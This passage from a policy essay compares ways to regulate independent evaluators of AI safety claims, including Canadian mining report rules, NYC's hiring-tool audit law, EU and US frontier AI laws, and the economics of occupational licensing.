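
In the first large check after the 2011 revision of the rule, the Ontario regulator found that 80% of the reports it reviewed broke the requirements in some way and 40% had at least one major problem, according to Borden Ladner Gervais' *OSC Finds Mining Technical Report Disclosure Unacceptable*.

The Canadian Securities Administrators' later *Review of Mineral Resource Estimates in Technical Reports* (2020) covered 86 reports that supported mineral resource estimates. Staff scored each report on 33 points, and colleagues blindly repeated some of the reviews to check that the scoring was consistent. Staff found ten reports so inadequate that the companies had to amend and refile them. Six needed more explanation. In the other four, the estimate itself had to change, and one company withdrew its estimate completely.

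More than 20% of the reports did not fully explain how the qualified person had verified the data, the weakness that Bre-X exposed. More than 40% gave incomplete information on project-specific risks, sometimes offering only general warnings about mining.

The two reviews covered different things, so the fall from 40% with major problems to 12% refiled does not measure improvement. Neither review shows how many bad estimates the rule prevented, but both show that licensed professionals with years of experience still sign poor reports. The regulators could catch these reports because each company had to file a document containing a named person's reasoning. They can also send complaints about that person to the relevant professional association.

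### An AI version in one sentence

A drafter who copied section 5, the main rule, would leave a gap. It lets a company either base its statement on a qualified person's work or get her approval, so a company that chooses the first option can put her findings into its own words. The signed confirmation in section 25 helps, but when a company announces a new estimate in a news release, it usually has 45 days to file the report and the confirmation. A misleading claim about a new AI model would have done its work by then. The AI rule should therefore require approval of the actual wording before publication:

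> A developer must not publish a statement that an AI system is safe, or lacks a named danger, unless a qualified evaluator independent of the developer has had access to all the relevant evidence and has confirmed in writing, before publication, that the statement fairly and accurately represents that evidence and its limits.

The rule covers only reassuring statements, so a developer that discovers a danger can warn people immediately. It also leaves outsiders free to test models and publish what they find.

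In the virus example, the evaluator would refuse to approve the claim "our models cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus". The developer could instead publish a sentence about novices, older models and three laboratory tasks, or say nothing.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold would be harder to approve, because an independent evaluator would have to decide whether "has not crossed" fairly described mixed evidence. She might approve it only if Anthropic added that the judgment was close or that its method could miss a sudden jump. Anthropic would still set the threshold, but it would no longer decide alone how to describe the result.

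The rule depends on strict evaluators, and a developer could still try several until one approved its claim. The law should therefore require developers to disclose any evaluator's refusal to approve a claim. The law also needs to define "qualified evaluator". It can't borrow a definition, as the mining regulators did, because existing AI credentials don't test the necessary skills.

A developer might respond by publishing less, so the rule works better alongside a duty to report test results. The province would have to defend the rule in court, since the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects commercial expression. A rule limited to developers' claims about specific dangers would be easier to justify than one covering everyone who writes about AI.

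### Licensing the work

Ontario's Public Accounting Act, 2004 requires a licence for audits and similar engagements on financial statements when the accountant can reasonably expect a third party to rely on the result.

The province's Professional Engineers Act is much broader. It covers work such as evaluating, advising and reporting when that work requires engineering principles and concerns the protection of life, health, property, economic interests, the public welfare or the environment. Read literally, this could already cover some AI evaluations, such as testing a model that controls a power station. The engineering regulator does not seem to have applied the Act to AI evaluators in general, but a drafter should ask for its view. The Act also lets an unlicensed person do engineering work if a licensed engineer takes responsibility for it, which would suit evaluation teams whose members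 have different skills.

Suppose Ontario required a licence for "evaluating an AI system". If this meant any test of what a system can do or how it behaves, a shopkeeper who asked two chatbots the same ten questions before buying one would need a licence. The province could narrow the definition to tests that other people may rely on, or narrow it again to tests that someone is paid to do:

| Who is testing | Any test | Tests others may rely on | Paid tests others may rely on |
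|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper choosing a chatbot | Needs a licence | Free | Free |
| Academics publishing a trial of AI help in a laboratory | Need a licence | Need a licence | Probably need one, if salaries count as payment |
| A journalist reporting on a chatbot's medical advice | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Probably needs one, if salaries count as payment |
| A security researcher reporting a flaw for a reward | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
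| A developer's staff testing a model for its system card | Need a licence | Need a licence | Probably need one, if salaries count as payment |
| A firm testing a model for a hospital | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

Payment is a poor test for separating professional audits from journalism and research. That test would hurt security researchers most, because many companies pay rewards to anyone who reports a flaw, whatever their qualifications.

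Accounting avoids most of this because the licence covers a formal opinion on a company's financial statements. Analysts and journalists can study the same statements and call them false. In 2011 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, accused the Toronto-listed timber company Sino-Forest of fraud. Ernst & Young, a licensed auditor, had approved the company's accounts. The Ontario Securities Commission found in 2017 that Sino-Forest had committed fraud. If Ontario had reserved all financial analysis for accountants, the law might have stopped Muddy Waters from publishing its accusation, which would have protected Ernst & Young.

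An AI licence should be equally narrow, covering only formal opinions on a developer's safety claims. On its own, such a licence would still let a developer publish its claims without an opinion. In accounting, other laws require many companies to have audited accounts, and the licence only determines who may sign them. An AI licence also would not stop the virus announcement, because the evaluator was licensed and did her work well.

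In Quebec, the work of the academics and security researchers in the table would be good evidence against putting evaluators in the Professional Code's exclusive class.

### New York City's required audit

New York City requires an audit but does not require the auditor to hold a credential. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

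The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The definition does not mention training, an exam or experience.

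The calculation is simple. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and leaves much else to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

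#### Few audits and little enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices soon after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies when a tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor, so if two companies use the same software, only one may need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

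The Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools. Their withdrawal may have spared some applicants from biased software, but it doesn't show that the human decisions replacing the software were fairer.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department agreed to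 most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training for its staff.

An employer can face a penalty of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, far more than any penalty in Ontario's title law. A penalty has little effect if the regulator doesn't receive complaints and can't recognise a bad audit.

#### What the audits were like

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, from 11 known auditors. Most used data from real applicants, but 16% of the audit reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results didn't measure how the tool treated real people.

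Missing information was more common. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 people whose sex was unknown. If all of them were women, it selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

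Some companies still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. An auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' details were missing.

Requiring a credentialed auditor might have prevented the worst of this, since a competent auditor would not test a hiring tool with random scores. But it would not have made applicants state their race, given auditors better access or changed the city's formula. Gerchick and colleagues note that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) had trouble getting the data they needed.

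They recommend that such laws require companies to keep old versions of their audits online and to send every audit to the regulator, which should publish them all in one place. Both would help with AI safety claims. If the developer in the virus example had to publish a proper summary of the trial, a journalist could compare it with the announcement and see that they did not match. But as the hiring vendor's claim shows, a required audit also gives a company something to exaggerate.

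A broad ban on unlicensed evaluation might also have stopped Gerchick and colleagues, who exposed the weak audits. They work for a civil liberties organisation and several universities, and they recalculated how hiring tools might treat different groups, which could have required a licence.

### Accrediting organisations

A law that requires an audit can also require that an accredited organisation do it. Accreditation suits AI audits better than a personal licence in one respect, because the accreditor can assess the skills of a whole team.

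The European Union's AI Act uses this approach for some "high-risk" systems. National authorities designate organisations called notified bodies, which must be independent of the developers they assess, employ competent staff and carry liability insurance. However, developers of most high-risk systems listed in the Act, including hiring tools, can assess their own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment under other EU laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, so drafters are unlikely to get much evidence from them yet.

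ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The requirements cover the certifier's impartiality and its auditors' competence, and an accreditation body can use them to check a firm such as Schellman. This should make the certificates more reliable, but they would still assess how a company manages AI and not what a model can do.

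For model tests, a better starting point is ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Accredited laboratories often have to analyse samples whose contents the test organiser already knows. A regulator could check AI evaluators in the same way, by giving whole organisations the hidden-skill test suggested earlier for individuals. Repeating the test every year would show whether a firm had declined after its best people left.

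### What the frontier AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, the Act allows developers to report that they used no outside evaluators.

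The Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This rule restricts what developers themselves may say, and it does not require a credential. If the virus in the example could kill enough people to meet the Act's definition of a catastrophe, the announcement might well breach the Act in California.

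New York State's RAISE Act is similar and does not appear to require developers to hire outside evaluators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU goes further, although partly through a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. The code, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator.

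The code describes a qualified evaluator by expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and ability to keep information secure. It does not require a title or certificate. This is a sensible start while the credentials are immature, but the developer judges, at least at first, whether an evaluator qualifies. The European Commission can challenge that judgment, and the AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

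Therefore, none of the three requires an evaluator to hold a personal credential. An Ontario or Quebec title would have no special status under any of them, though it might help an evaluator show that she meets the EU code's description.

### The price of keeping people out

Economists have long compared certification, which shows buyers who is qualified, with licensing, which bars everyone else from doing the work. A reserved title is close to certification because people can still hire someone without the title.

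In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman preferred certification to licensing because it informs buyers and leaves the choice to them. He thought professions used licensing to limit competition. But he recognised a stronger argument for licensing when bad work harms people outside the transaction, such as when an incompetent physician causes an epidemic. Anthropic's biology tests concern a similar danger, so this argument supports stronger rules for claims based on them than for a claim about a chatbot's tax advice.

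Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) explains how a minimum standard can help buyers. Suppose a careful evaluation costs an evaluator $100,000 and is worth $120,000 to a buyer, while a careless one costs $20,000 and is worth $20,000. If buyers can't tell them apart and expect half to be careless, they will pay at most $70,000. Careful evaluators can't cover their costs, so they leave the market. Banning careless evaluations would let buyers pay for careful ones with confidence. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, which is a reason to leave the final decision to a regulator.

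In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986), Carl Shapiro argues that when everyone in a profession must train more, customers who care a lot about quality benefit, and those who would have accepted cheaper, simpler work lose. A hospital might gladly pay more for a licensed AI evaluator, while a small charity that wants a basic check of its chatbot might end up without one.

One of the better measurements comes from American health care, where states differ in what nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) may do without a doctor. Morris Kleiner and three colleagues compared these rules in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016) and found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no improvement in infant mortality. The nurses were already trained and licensed, so this is evidence against reserving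 too much work for doctors, but it doesn't show that untrained people would do as well. AI evaluation has far fewer experienced people than medicine, so shutting some of them out could raise prices more, but nobody has measured this.

These arguments mostly assume that the buyer wants good work. A developer paying for an evaluation may prefer a lenient one, because other people would bear the harm from a mistake. A licence keeps out incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't change what the developer wants from the licensed ones.

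### The five designs compared

Restricting the statement is the only design that directly stops the developer's announcement in the virus example, and it leaves independent researchers alone. It would work best with a required audit for the most serious dangers, so that a developer could not avoid scrutiny by making no statement.

| Design | Working example | Effect on the virus announcement | Can outsiders still test and publish? | Main weakness |
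|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | Ontario's financial planners | None | Yes | Does not cover developers' claims |
| Title plus offer | Quebec's financial planners | None | Yes, but offering audits needs a certificate | Does not cover a developer's account of its own model |
| Restricted statement | National Instrument 43-101 | Blocks it unless an evaluator wrongly approves it | Yes | Developers may look for a lenient evaluator or say less |
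| Required audit | Local Law 144 | Does not block it, but gives readers a summary to compare it with | Yes | Poor audits and weak enforcement |
| Restricted work | Ontario's public accountants | None if the evaluator has a licence | Only if the definition is narrow | Fewer evaluators and higher prices |
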